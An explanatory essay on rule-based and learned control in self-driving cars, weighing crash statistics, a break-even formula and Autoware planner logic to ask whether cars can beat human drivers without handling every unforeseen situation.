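# Rule-based and learned control in self-driving cars, and whether a car can be safer than human drivers without handling every unforeseen situation

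## The question and the terms it needs

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and watches traffic for all or part of a trip. Google started work on one in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States. Developers build the driving software mainly by writing driving rules by hand or by training a model on recorded and simulated driving to make the decisions. With either method, the car will eventually meet a situation its developers didn't anticipate, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that a car cannot match a sober human driver until it can handle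 such situations, while others hold that a car that rarely errs in ordinary traffic can be safer overall even if it sometimes fails badly in strange situations.

### The exchange of February 2020

Both positions appear in a comment thread from early 2020. In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had just proposed some early signs that human-level AI was near. Etzioni called them canaries, after the birds miners carried to warn of gas. The self-driving car was one, because AI "can fail catastrophically in atypical situations", such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Aryeh Englander (2020) responded with a list of notes, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where AI risk is a regular topic. In one note, Englander suggested that whoever puts fully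 self-driving cars on the road will first have to solve limited versions of the AI safety problem.

A reader on LessWrong asked why, objecting that a car's goals are clear and that missing an object in the snow has little to do with AI safety. Another commenter, skeptical of the cars of the day, answered that the hard part is deciding what to do when it is snowing and there is an object the car cannot identify. Even with perfect information about its surroundings, a car would meet things that fit none of its categories, and braking for all of them would make the ride slow and frustrating. The skeptic wrote that "a self-driving car which cannot correctly handle unrecognized objects is not safe," and gave the example of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had noticed something unusual and then waited for a second.

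The objector thought this made the task sound harder than it is, and that the car only needed to see that something with mass was moving into its lane. The skeptic agreed that driving is a smaller problem than AI safety in general, but said the car also has to notice things that have not yet entered the lane and predict their paths. It has to do this even when its label for an object changes or is wrong, and despite reflections, pictures of objects and missing lane markings.

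Another commenter under *New article from Oren Etzioni* framed the dispute by replying that people are not safe either. The commenter argued that people react more slowly than machines, especially when drunk, and that for every crash a machine causes by failing to recognize an object, there is a human crash caused by slow reaction or inattention. The commenter then asked, "Why give preference to human failure modes?"

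The skeptic responded with a more precise claim, that self-driving cars will not become as safe as sober humans without handling unrecognized objects and other unusual situations, because "weird stuff occurs often enough in the real world" to make that necessary. This is better than the original claim because evidence could show it to be false. "A car that cannot handle unrecognized objects is not safe" comes close to a definition of the word "safe", and no crash record could refute it. The new claim is a prediction about how often odd situations arise and how much harm follows when a car handles them badly. If they are rare enough, or if most of them end with the car standing harmlessly in the road, a car could fail in many of them and still do less damage than people do, since average risk depends on how often a failure occurs as well as how bad it is.

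Someone asked for evidence and linked to an article about the crash figures that Tesla, the electric-car maker, publishes for its Autopilot system. The skeptic observed that drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are fewer because conditions are simpler. If Tesla had figures showing an advantage over sober humans in the conditions where most crashes happen, the company would be "shouting that fact from the rooftops". Another reader doubted this, because Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that a fair standard would be ten times safer than human driving, so a study showing Autopilot to be 10% safer would do the company little good. The reader also objected that nobody had a settled definition of "conditions where most accidents occur". The argument from Tesla's silence was reasonable at the time, but it depends on what companies choose to publish and weakens as soon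 as one of them publishes more. Autopilot's record also could not have shown how a car performs without a human driver, because a human driver supervises the system.

### Who is driving, and where

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels by the human's role.

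| Level | SAE's name | What the human does while the system is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | All the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with help such as adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watches the road and stays ready to take over at all times |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, under certain conditions |
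| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, under any conditions |

The most important distinction for the 2020 dispute is between Level 2, where a person supervises the car, and Level 4, where nobody does. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, while Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare, and IIHS reports that no Level 5 vehicle exists as of July 2026. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis.

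An SAE level describes how the designers intended the car and driver to share the driving, regardless of how people use the system. Someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver in SAE's terms. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. A Level 2 system's crash record reflects the performance of both the machine and the person supervising it. The supervisor may catch the machine's mistakes, but may also grow bored or trust the machine too much, as IIHS warns, and the pair may then do worse than the figures for either would suggest.

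A Level 4 automated driving system works inside an operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather its developers built it for. Standards call this the operational design domain. A narrow domain excludes some strange situations. For example, a car that never drives in snow does not have to find the lane under it. But developers define the domain by properties they can name in advance, and many strange situations still occur inside it. Hackaday's *Why Do Self-Driving Cars Keep Causing Traffic Jams* (2023) mentions a Waymo car that got caught up near a parade and eventually moved out of the way in response to a police officer's hand signals. This happened on a street inside the car's domain.

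Conditions can also move outside the domain during a trip, and the car then needs a fallback, which is what happens when it cannot continue normally. At Level 3 the fallback is the person in the driver's seat, and if that person doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane. At Level 4 the system must bring the car to a low-risk state by itself. In heavy fog, for example, a car that can no longer see the road may calculate that going further is too dangerous but lack a human's skill at finding a safe place to pull over. As Hackaday describes, it then stops where it is and blocks the street. Nobody is hurt, at least at first, but the traffic behind cannot move, so whether the stop counts as a failure depends on who is judging it.

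### How the software drives

Driving software repeats five steps many times a second. It senses the surroundings with cameras, radar (which measures radio echoes) and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It recognizes objects in the data, such as a cyclist or a parked van. It predicts where each will go, plans a path and a speed, and carries out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes.

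An error in one step need not cause a crash if the next step can tolerate it. *New NTSB report is out*, a blog post on the federal investigation of the Uber crash, argues that all systems misclassify things, and that failing to recognize a pedestrian is acceptable so long as the software still tracks the object and detects that it is heading into the lane. Uber's software had no history of the woman's movement, so even when it classified her as a bicyclist 2.6 seconds before impact, it had no path for her. *Uber Self-Driving Crash*, a post by a Google employee, describes another fault, between prediction and planning. If the software predicted that a pedestrian would probably be out of the way, it planned as though this were certain, even with a 49% chance that the pedestrian would still be in the way.

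This bears on the argument that machines are safer because they are faster. A reader commenting on *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, attributes human drivers' trouble to having too little time to gather information, process it and act. The reader grants that machines may gather information faster but denies that they yet process it or act fast enough. The Uber case suggests that speed was not the whole problem, since the car had seconds to respond and used them poorly.

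Rule-based control computes driving decisions from conditions and formulas that engineers wrote down. A rule might keep the car two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. A skeptic writing in 2020 passed on a secondhand account from a former member of Tesla's Autopilot team that the system kept its lane mainly with hand-written code that looked for a yellow or white strip with darker color on both sides. That was good enough for most highway driving. An engineer can read such a rule and name places where it will fail, such as a road with worn paint. When a new case turns up, someone can add another rule. The blogger egdaylight describes, without admiration, this patching of one corner case after another.

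In learned control, decisions come from a model that developers train on driving data or simulated driving. For recognition, the training data includes images labeled with what they show, such as a pedestrian or a tree, and the model then predicts the labels for new images. Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path or steering commands. In 2020, the skeptic doubted that any company had a working end-to-end system, and believed that projects used learning only for parts of the job, such as recognizing objects. Because engineers do not write a learned system's individual decisions, they cannot look up the line of code that produced one.

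A combined system adds a separate safety layer to a learned driver. The learned driver produces a plan, and the safety layer checks or limits it, for instance by rejecting any path that passes too close to a detected object.

### What counts as unforeseen

A condition is unforeseen for a given version of a driving system if the developers had not identified it before they put that version on the road. Engineers also call it an unknown unknown. An expected condition is one that the developers identified and then designed, trained or tested for. An unforeseen condition may be common or rare, and the car may handle it well or badly. Once a car has met the condition and an engineer has written it up, it is no longer unforeseen for the next version.

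Whether a condition counts as unforeseen depends on how detailed its description is. Nothing in the road is unforeseen if the description is just "something in the road", but every scene is unforeseen if the description goes down to the color of a pedestrian's shoes. A workable description includes only what affects how the car should respond, such as whether the pedestrian is bouncing, and so leaves out the shoes.

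People confuse several other kinds of problems with unforeseen situations. One is the rare but foreseen event, such as fog thick enough to blind the sensors, which may be rare in a given city but is known to developers. Cruise, a robotaxi company, publicly discussed the difficulty of bad weather and fitted wipers and air blowers to keep its sensors clean.

A known weakness is a problem the developers identified and left in place. Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) gives a likely explanation for Autopilot's trouble with stationary objects at high speed. Simple radar cannot tell a stopped car in the lane from a sign beside it, so Tesla's software gave the radar less weight at high speed to keep the car from braking for billboards. The developers accepted that trade-off and relied on the driver to respond to obstacles the car missed. A component fault, by contrast, is a failure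 in the car itself under ordinary conditions, such as a loss of all electrical power on a clear road.

Companies have a motive to blur these terms. "Edge case" can mean any of them, and *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* criticizes public relations staff for using the phrase to deflect an embarrassing news story. A condition can also be unforeseen even though it was easy to foresee. For example, a team that never considered that people cross the road away from crosswalks is still at fault for the omission.

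Machine-learning engineers use a related term, "out-of-distribution", for data whose statistics differ from those of the training data. If a company collects its driving data only on sunny days, rain is out-of-distribution, even though the engineers know that the car will encounter it. A situation can also be unforeseen without being out-of-distribution, because millions of miles of recorded driving may contain situations that no engineer listed but that the model has learned from.

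A failure can also surprise the developers on a road that looks ordinary. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and risks a collision from behind. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, though a human driver would see nothing unusual there. So "unforeseen by the developers" and "strange to a person" are separate properties, and the 2020 thread's talk of weird stuff conflated them.

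A car may handle an unforeseen condition well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses an interview in which a journalist asked Andrew Ng, founder of the self-driving company Drive.AI, whether current systems could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng expected that they could, although they would never have seen one. This was an opinion rather than a test result, but it is plausible because software that tracks any solid moving object and keeps its distance does not need to recognize a pogo stick. The skeptic's claim therefore requires evidence about unforeseen conditions that cars handle badly, which may be far fewer than the unforeseen conditions they meet.

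### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the 2020 thread consists of people answering different questions. Whether a car handles everything that can happen in its operating domain depends on its worst moments. A single bad failure shows that it doesn't, while no amount of good driving quite proves that it does. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, argued that self-driving had lagged behind other uses of AI mainly because researchers' benchmarks reward a model for its average performance, and driving demands more than a good average.

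The average crash rate is the right measure of whether a car crashes less than people do. Etzioni favored deploying limited self-driving cars once they reduced accident rates, but reserved the term "canary" for cars that drive at a human level. IIHS has since found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, at a time when no car could drive under all conditions. This supports treating the two questions separately. It doesn't refute the skeptic's sharpened claim, which was about sober drivers, because the human figure includes drunk and drowsy ones. A skeptic could also reply that Waymo's cars do well because they have learned to handle many unusual situations.

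A third question is whether anyone can prove that a car is safer, since it could be safer for years before anyone could show it. Gitlin, in *Car makers can’t “drive their way to safety” with self-driving cars*, argued that it is close to impossible to collect enough road miles to show this statistically, and that makers would need other methods. The skeptic took the lack of published figures as strong evidence that the advantage did not exist. That inference works only if the figures would have been easy to produce and a company would have wanted to publish them. Outsiders still cannot easily check. Federal rules in the United States require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Of the companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any of the others.

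## The argument from average risk

The commenter who asked in 2020 why anyone should prefer human failure modes was arguing from averages. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A driver's total risk is a sum over conditions: how often the driver meets each one, times how often the driver crashes in it.
2. Most human crashes happen in ordinary conditions, which the car's developers expected.
3. In ordinary conditions the car crashes much less often than people do.
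4. In unforeseen conditions the car may crash more often than people do, but these extra crashes are fewer than the crashes it avoids in ordinary driving.
5. So the car is safer overall.

Summing over conditions is only arithmetic, and the conclusion follows if the premises are true. People dispute whether the premises are true, and the fourth is the hardest to check.

Public advocates of driverless cars usually give a shorter version. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices in the United States. Smart Cities Dive reported in July 2026 that he wanted people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compared the cars to a drug so effective that researchers end the trial early because it would be wrong to keep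 giving anyone the placebo. The co-author of a forthcoming book, also quoted there, replied that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. Several readers thought this got drug trials wrong. Researchers expect some patients to die in a cancer trial, and they stop it if patients on the drug do worse than those without it.

### The break-even formula

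Suppose people and the car drive the same number of miles in the same mix of conditions. Let *f* be the share of human crashes that happen in conditions the car's developers did not foresee. Let *r* be the car's crash rate divided by the human rate in expected conditions, and let *k* be the same ratio in unforeseen conditions. Out of every 100 human crashes, 100(1 − *f*) happen in expected conditions, where the car has *r* times as many. The other 100*f* happen in unforeseen conditions, where the car has *k* times as many. The car's total, as a fraction of the human total, is therefore

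(1 − *f*)*r* + *fk*

and the car is safer if this comes to less than 1. The same condition can also be written as *f*(*k* − 1) < (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*). The left side is the car's extra crashes in unforeseen conditions and the right side is the crashes it avoids in expected ones, so this is the fourth premise in symbols.

If a car crashes one-fifth as often as people in expected conditions, *r* = 0.2. If 5% of human crashes happen in unforeseen conditions, the car's crashes in expected conditions come to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 of the human total. That leaves 0.81 for unforeseen conditions, and 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2. The car could therefore crash up to 16 times as often as people in unforeseen conditions and still have fewer crashes overall. If 30% of human crashes happen in unforeseen conditions, the limit drops to 0.86 / 0.30, or just under 3 times.

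The table gives the largest *k* at which the car still breaks even.

| Share of human crashes in unforeseen conditions (*f*) | *r* = 0 (never crashes in expected conditions) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 51 | 21 |
| 5% | 20 | 16 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Once a car is good at ordinary driving, further improvement there does little to raise the limit on how much worse than humans it can be in unforeseen conditions. At *f* = 5%, cutting its ordinary crash rate from a fifth of the human rate to zero raises the limit only from 16 to 20. The share of crashes that happen in unforeseen conditions affects the limit far more.

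The formula assumes that the car and human drivers meet the same mix of conditions. A taxi fleet that works downtown probably meets more parades per mile than the average driver, and a fleet that stays parked during snowstorms avoids the surprises they cause. Either difference would change the car's total even if it drove just as well.

### People's skill with the unexpected

People's skill at handling strange situations is part of why *f* is small. One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* described this skill as choosing a cautious action in a new situation, such as slowing down for something ahead that the driver doesn't understand. The better people are at this, the fewer of their crashes happen in such situations, and the harder it is for the car to match them there. So *k* goes up as *f* goes down, and evidence that *f* is small is not enough to support the argument.

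An invented example shows how the two cancel. Suppose people drive 100 million miles and crash 400 times. One million of those miles are in unforeseen conditions, and 20 of the crashes happen there, so *f* is 5%. The car crashes 100 times in the same million miles, so *k* is 5 and *fk* is 0.25. Now suppose people had only 10 crashes in unforeseen conditions and 390 elsewhere. Then *f* would fall to 2.5%, *k* would rise to 10, and *fk* would still be 0.25. The product is the car's crashes in unforeseen conditions divided by all human crashes, which is 100 out of 400 in both cases. Human crash records alone therefore can't determine *fk*, even if they clearly show that people rarely crash because of something unusual. We also need to know how often the car meets unforeseen conditions and how often it then crashes.

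The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how large each part could be from the total, which is easier to measure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the source of the IIHS figure of 68% fewer crashes, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. A 68% drop is a ratio of 0.32, and the ratio for crashes with nonfatal injuries was 0.19. These ratios cover every condition the cars met, so they estimate the whole sum, not *r*. Because both parts of the sum are positive, neither can be larger than the total. If the total for injury crashes is 0.19 and *f* is 5%, then *r* is at most 0.2 and *k* is at most 3.8, far below the limit of 16.

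If *f* were 30%, *k* could be no more than about 0.6, and the cars would already be better than people in unforeseen conditions. The larger the share of human crashes that involve such conditions, the better the cars must already be at handling them. This is a problem for the skeptic of 2020, whose case rested on unforeseen conditions being common. However, the bound is imprecise because it is based on 14 injury crashes, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.11 to 0.32. The bound also can't account for a kind of failure so rare that it has not happened yet.

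### Counting harm instead of crashes

So far every crash has counted equally, whether it scraped a bumper or killed someone. To weigh crashes by harm, let *f* be the share of human-caused harm that arises in unforeseen conditions, and let *r* and *k* compare harm per mile instead of crashes per mile. The same formula applies, but the result may differ.

If the car in the invented example has an *r* of 0.2, it has 76 crashes in ordinary conditions and 100 in unforeseen ones, for a total of 176, compared with 400 for people. If the average human crash does one unit of harm, the car's ordinary crashes do the same, and its crashes in unforeseen conditions do four units each, the car causes 476 units of harm and people cause 400. The car is then more dangerous than human drivers, despite having fewer than half as many crashes. In this example, that is true whenever the car's crashes in unforeseen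 conditions do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as the average human crash.

A few deaths would be enough to cancel the car's advantage. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *2023 Minnesota Crash Facts* reports that fatal crashes were less than 1% of the state's crashes that year but 33% of the economic loss. One fatal crash therefore cost at least 49 times as much as the average nonfatal one. At those costs, the advantage would disappear if eight of the car's hundred crashes were fatal.

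So far, Waymo's ratio is lower for injury crashes than for crashes in general. Part of that difference comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt.

### Where and why people crash

The premise that most human crashes happen in ordinary conditions is well supported if "ordinary" refers to weather and type of maneuver. In the 2024 census of fatal crashes kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, 31,630 of 36,297 crashes (87%) happened in normal weather, though fewer than half of those were in daylight. In the cities where Waymo operated, 94% of human crashes were on dry roads. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019)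 sorts crashes by what was happening just before them, such as one car closing on another from behind. Nine groups of scenarios covered 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones.

These numbers aren't enough to determine *f*. Every developer expects rain, so most of the 13% of fatal crashes outside normal weather don't involve unforeseen situations. Unforeseen situations can also occur in normal conditions, such as when a sofa falls off a truck on a dry road at noon. The scenario groups are also broad enough to put a pedestrian on a pogo stick together with one who is walking. Most human crashes look familiar at the level of detail that police write down, which is consistent with an *f* of a few percent but doesn't rule out a larger one.

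The causes of crashes by human drivers also suggest that *f* is small, because many involve the driver's state rather than anything unusual on the road. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths that year, or 1.19 per 100 million miles.

| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver over the blood-alcohol threshold of 0.08 | 11,904 | 30% |
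| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% |
| A distracted driver | 3,208 | 8.2% |
| A drowsy driver | 644 | 1.6% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. About a third of the alcohol-impaired drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes were also speeding. The figures for distraction and drowsiness are probably too low, since police can test a driver's blood for alcohol but often have to rely on the driver's word about phone use or lack of sleep. Drunk driving mostly happens on ordinary roads in ordinary weather. The National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that 88% of alcohol-impaired crashes happen in good weather and about 69% happen at night.

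Of the 41,912 passenger-vehicle drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, about 68% were neither alcohol-impaired nor speeding. Many of them were presumably in crashes caused by someone who was, but others made an ordinary mistake while sober and within the speed limit. Leaving out every death in an alcohol-impaired crash, without reducing the miles driven, lowers the death rate from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles. A car with a fifth of the general human rate would have a little under 30% of that lower rate. Sober drivers are a harder standard to beat, but the difference between their death rate and the general rate is much smaller than a factor of five.

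### The 94% figure

Advocates of self-driving cars have often supported the argument with the statistic that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a two-page fact sheet, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. It was often the last in a chain of failures. Investigators assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. In the remaining 2%, it was unknown.

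The fact sheet warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. The critical reason is the last failure in a chain, which tends to be the driver's because the driver is usually the last one able to do anything. If a car slides off a badly designed curve because the driver took it too fast, the critical reason is assigned to the driver and the curve is not counted. The investigators also only looked at the vehicles from the outside, so they would have missed most internal faults.

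Similar figures are much older. Stanford CIS (2013) traced several of them, including a British study from 1980 that put driver error, pedestrian error or impairment among the main factors in 95% of crashes. The site Visual Expert quotes David Shinar, who worked on an earlier American study of this kind, as saying that people cite it for the wrong reason. The study had identified behavior that, if different, would have prevented the crash. By that standard, failing to make an exceptionally skillful last-second swerve counts as driver error.

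The warning had little effect, even at NHTSA. Vice found the claim that 94% of serious crashes are "due to human error" on the regulator's own website, on a page about the benefits of automated vehicles. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, called the statistic misleading and said the Transportation Department should stop using it (Automotive Fleet, *Nation's Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat*, 2022). It was still in use in 2026, when Chen, Chu and colleagues wrote in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that human error is "responsible" for 94% of serious crashes.

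Even a correct version of the figure would not give *f* or *r*. A driver who misjudges a bizarre object in the road and hits it has made a human error, so the 94% includes crashes in unforeseen conditions. It also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented by paying attention. Replacing the driver with a machine would eliminate human errors, but the machine would make errors of its own.

The breakdown of the 94% is more useful because it shows which kinds of mistakes a car would have to avoid. In 41% of crashes with a driver-related reason, the driver failed to recognize something in time, through inattention, distraction or not looking properly. Another 33% involved a bad decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap. Poor control of the car accounted for 11%, and sleep and similar lapses for 7%.

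### What the car does better

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) uses crash files from the same survey to estimate which crashes self-driving cars would prevent. It assumes that the cars would see better than people and would never be drunk, ill or asleep, but would otherwise take the same risks as people. Crashes due only to errors of perception made up 23% of the total, and crashes with an incapacitated driver another 10%. The other two-thirds might still happen. Decisions such as speeding and illegal maneuvers had contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and a car that drove the way its passengers liked might make the same decisions.

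An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, called the study "fundamentally speculative" and said that driverless cars would prevent 72% of crashes, Carsales reported. In 2026, IIHS itself measured 68% fewer crashes, much closer to the industry's number. The figures are not quite comparable, because the forecasts were for a world in which every car drives itself, while Waymo's cars share the road with people who run into them. The measurement also didn't refute the 2020 study, which had said that cars could prevent more than a third of crashes if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Eric Teoh, who led the 2026 study, gave roughly that explanation in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). He said the cars don't get distracted or drunk, that as far as the researchers know they don't speed, and that none had run off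 the road into trees.

The differences between crash types support Teoh's explanation. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Both kinds of crash depend mainly on the car's own driving. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the sample was too small to rule out no difference. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes. Even a flawless car would therefore have an *r* above zero as long as people drive around it.

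Waymo's own comparison covers many more miles, 271.3 million up to June 2026, and shows a similar pattern. Compared with its human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 97% fewer injury crashes involving a single vehicle and 96% fewer at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The premise that the car is much better in ordinary conditions now has strong support for one company's cars on city streets.

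### Vance's case for human reliability

Despite their failings, human drivers rarely make fatal mistakes, according to a rough calculation in Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents*. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions. Recent death rates are close to Vance's starting figure. The 2024 rate works out to one death per 84 million miles, and the early estimate for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) works out to one per 101 million.

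Machine-learning researchers of the time had nothing comparable. The best models for reading handwritten digits got about 99.9% right on a standard test with only 10,000 images. Redwood Research, a lab working on worst-case behavior, had reached about 99.997% with a text model. Vance estimated that this was still about five orders of magnitude less reliable than a human driver. A test with 10,000 examples can't detect a failure that happens once in 10 billion tries. An average score also usually counts all mistakes equally, so a system loses as many points for misreading a billboard as for missing a child.

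Vance called this the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. But deaths per mile is also an average, so the calculation is compatible with adding up risk across driving conditions. It does undercut the idea that a high score on a recognition benchmark shows that a car is ready to drive more safely than people. It also shows how hard the human average is to beat when only the worst outcomes count.

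The weak point is the figure of 100 decisions per mile. One reader objected that most of those decisions are not matters of life and death, and that the driver can correct a wrong one with the next. Another partly credited the engineers who design roads and cars so that small errors do no damage. A machine can also correct its errors, because it makes a new judgment many times a second. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 judgments, and a crash takes three wrong judgments in a row, the chance of a crash is one in a billion for any three judgments, provided that the errors are independent. In ordinary driving they may be close to independent. In an unforeseen situation they probably aren't, because whatever causes one error is still there at the next judgment. A system with a modest error rate per judgment can therefore have a very low crash rate on familiar streets and a high one in strange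 situations, and a benchmark score would not show the difference.

Vance also cited real-world evidence: Google's self-driving project had still not deployed at large scale after thirteen years. That was a fair point in 2022 but is now out of date. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to the company figures that Teoh and colleagues used. Over the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. At Vance's 100 decisions per mile, the cars had one such crash in roughly 9 billion decisions, and human drivers would have had one in about 470 million. Vance used deaths alone, which are still too few to compare, since human drivers would cause only about three over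 that distance at the 2024 national rate.

So machines can reach the reliability that Vance thought was still far off, at least on the streets where Waymo operates. This took years of engineering around the models, much as Vance suggested in the post that it would. Vance had noted that self-driving systems combine several models inside a larger framework. On an earlier project, an ordering system for McDonald's drive-throughs, Vance's team had not let the language model generate any text, and people approved every line in advance.

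The post ends with the worry that commercial engineering might produce systems that are safe almost all the time but still fail catastrophically "in conditions that weren't anticipated". The newer figures do not remove this worry. If such a failure happened on average once in 500 million miles, there would be about a 58% chance of seeing none in Waymo's first 271 million miles.

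## Rule-based control and what written rules can guarantee

A good crash record can't rule out a rare, severe failure, so some engineers have tried to prove in advance that a car will not cause certain kinds of crash. Such a proof needs written driving rules, and what it can cover depends on how a rule-based planner works.

### Following the car ahead

A rule-based planner receives a description of the scene from the recognition and prediction software, finds the rules that apply, and computes an action from them. Some of the rules are formulas. A well-known one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* introduced for simulating traffic. It sets the acceleration of a car that is following another:

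acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*V*)⁴ − (*G*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *V* is the speed it would settle at on an empty road, *a* is its maximum acceleration, and *s* is the gap to the car ahead. *G* is the gap it ought to have, which *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) gives as

*G* = *m* + *vT* + *v*(*v* − *u*) / (2√(*ab*))

where *m* is the minimum gap in standing traffic, *T* is the time gap the car should keep, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, and *b* is a comfortable rate of braking. The last term makes *G* longer when the car is closing in.

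Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s, 40 meters behind another at the same speed. Let *V* be 20 m/s, *T* 1.5 seconds and *m* 2 meters, with *a* and *b* both 2 m/s². *G* is then 24.5 meters, which is less than the actual gap, so the car speeds up at 0.6 m/s². If the leader slows to 10 m/s, *G* rises to 43 meters and the car brakes at 1 m/s². If the gap had been 20 meters, the formula would give braking of 8 m/s², about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. The planner repeats the calculation at each time step, as *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025) describes.

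In the model, a following car never hits the car ahead because the formula makes it brake harder and harder as the gap closes, but a real car's tires limit how hard it can brake.

The formula has no term for the type of object ahead, so it applies to an elephant just as it does to a van. If the sensors missed the elephant, the planner would speed up as though the road were empty.

### Entering a junction

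For decisions such as when to enter a junction, programmers often use a state machine, which is a list of states with a behavior for each and written conditions for moving between them. ROS Index's *autoware_behavior_velocity_stop_line_module* documents a small one from Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a version released in September 2026. In the APPROACH state, the planner sets the target speed at the stop line to zero. When the car has stopped close enough to the line, the state changes to STOPPED. After a required waiting time, it changes to START, and the car may go.

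The programmers had to decide how close to the line a car must stop. A car with imprecise controls might need half a meter to stop once it starts moving, so if it halted 0.3 meters short and then tried to close the gap, it would roll over the line. The software therefore counts a car within a set distance of the line as having already stopped there, a rule that someone could write only after noticing the problem.

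The junction planner in Autoware's *Intersection* has more to check:

1. It takes from the map the lanes that conflict with the car's path, leaving out those over which the car has priority.
2. In the remaining lanes it picks out objects labeled as a car, bus, truck, trailer, motorcycle or bicycle that are heading along the lane.
3. It calculates when the car would enter and leave the junction.
4. It works out the area each object is predicted to cover during that time, with a margin of some seconds before and after.
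5. If that area overlaps the car's own, the state changes to STOP at once. It changes back to GO only after the way has stayed clear for a set period, which keeps the car from dithering.

If a building blocks the view of the crossing lanes, the car stops and then creeps forward until it can see them clearly enough. Once the car is too far into the junction to stop without braking hard, the planner no longer checks for collisions, so that the car doesn't halt in the middle.

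Every step depends on a description that somebody chose. The planner doesn't run unless the map labels the lane as going straight, left or right. Its list of objects doesn't include horse-drawn carriages, so it wouldn't wait for one approaching from the side to pass. The car might still stop for the carriage, because Autoware has a separate module for obstacles in the car's own path. The documentation also lists a known issue in which a car that has rolled too far over the stop line never leaves the STOP state.

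### What written rules buy and what they cost

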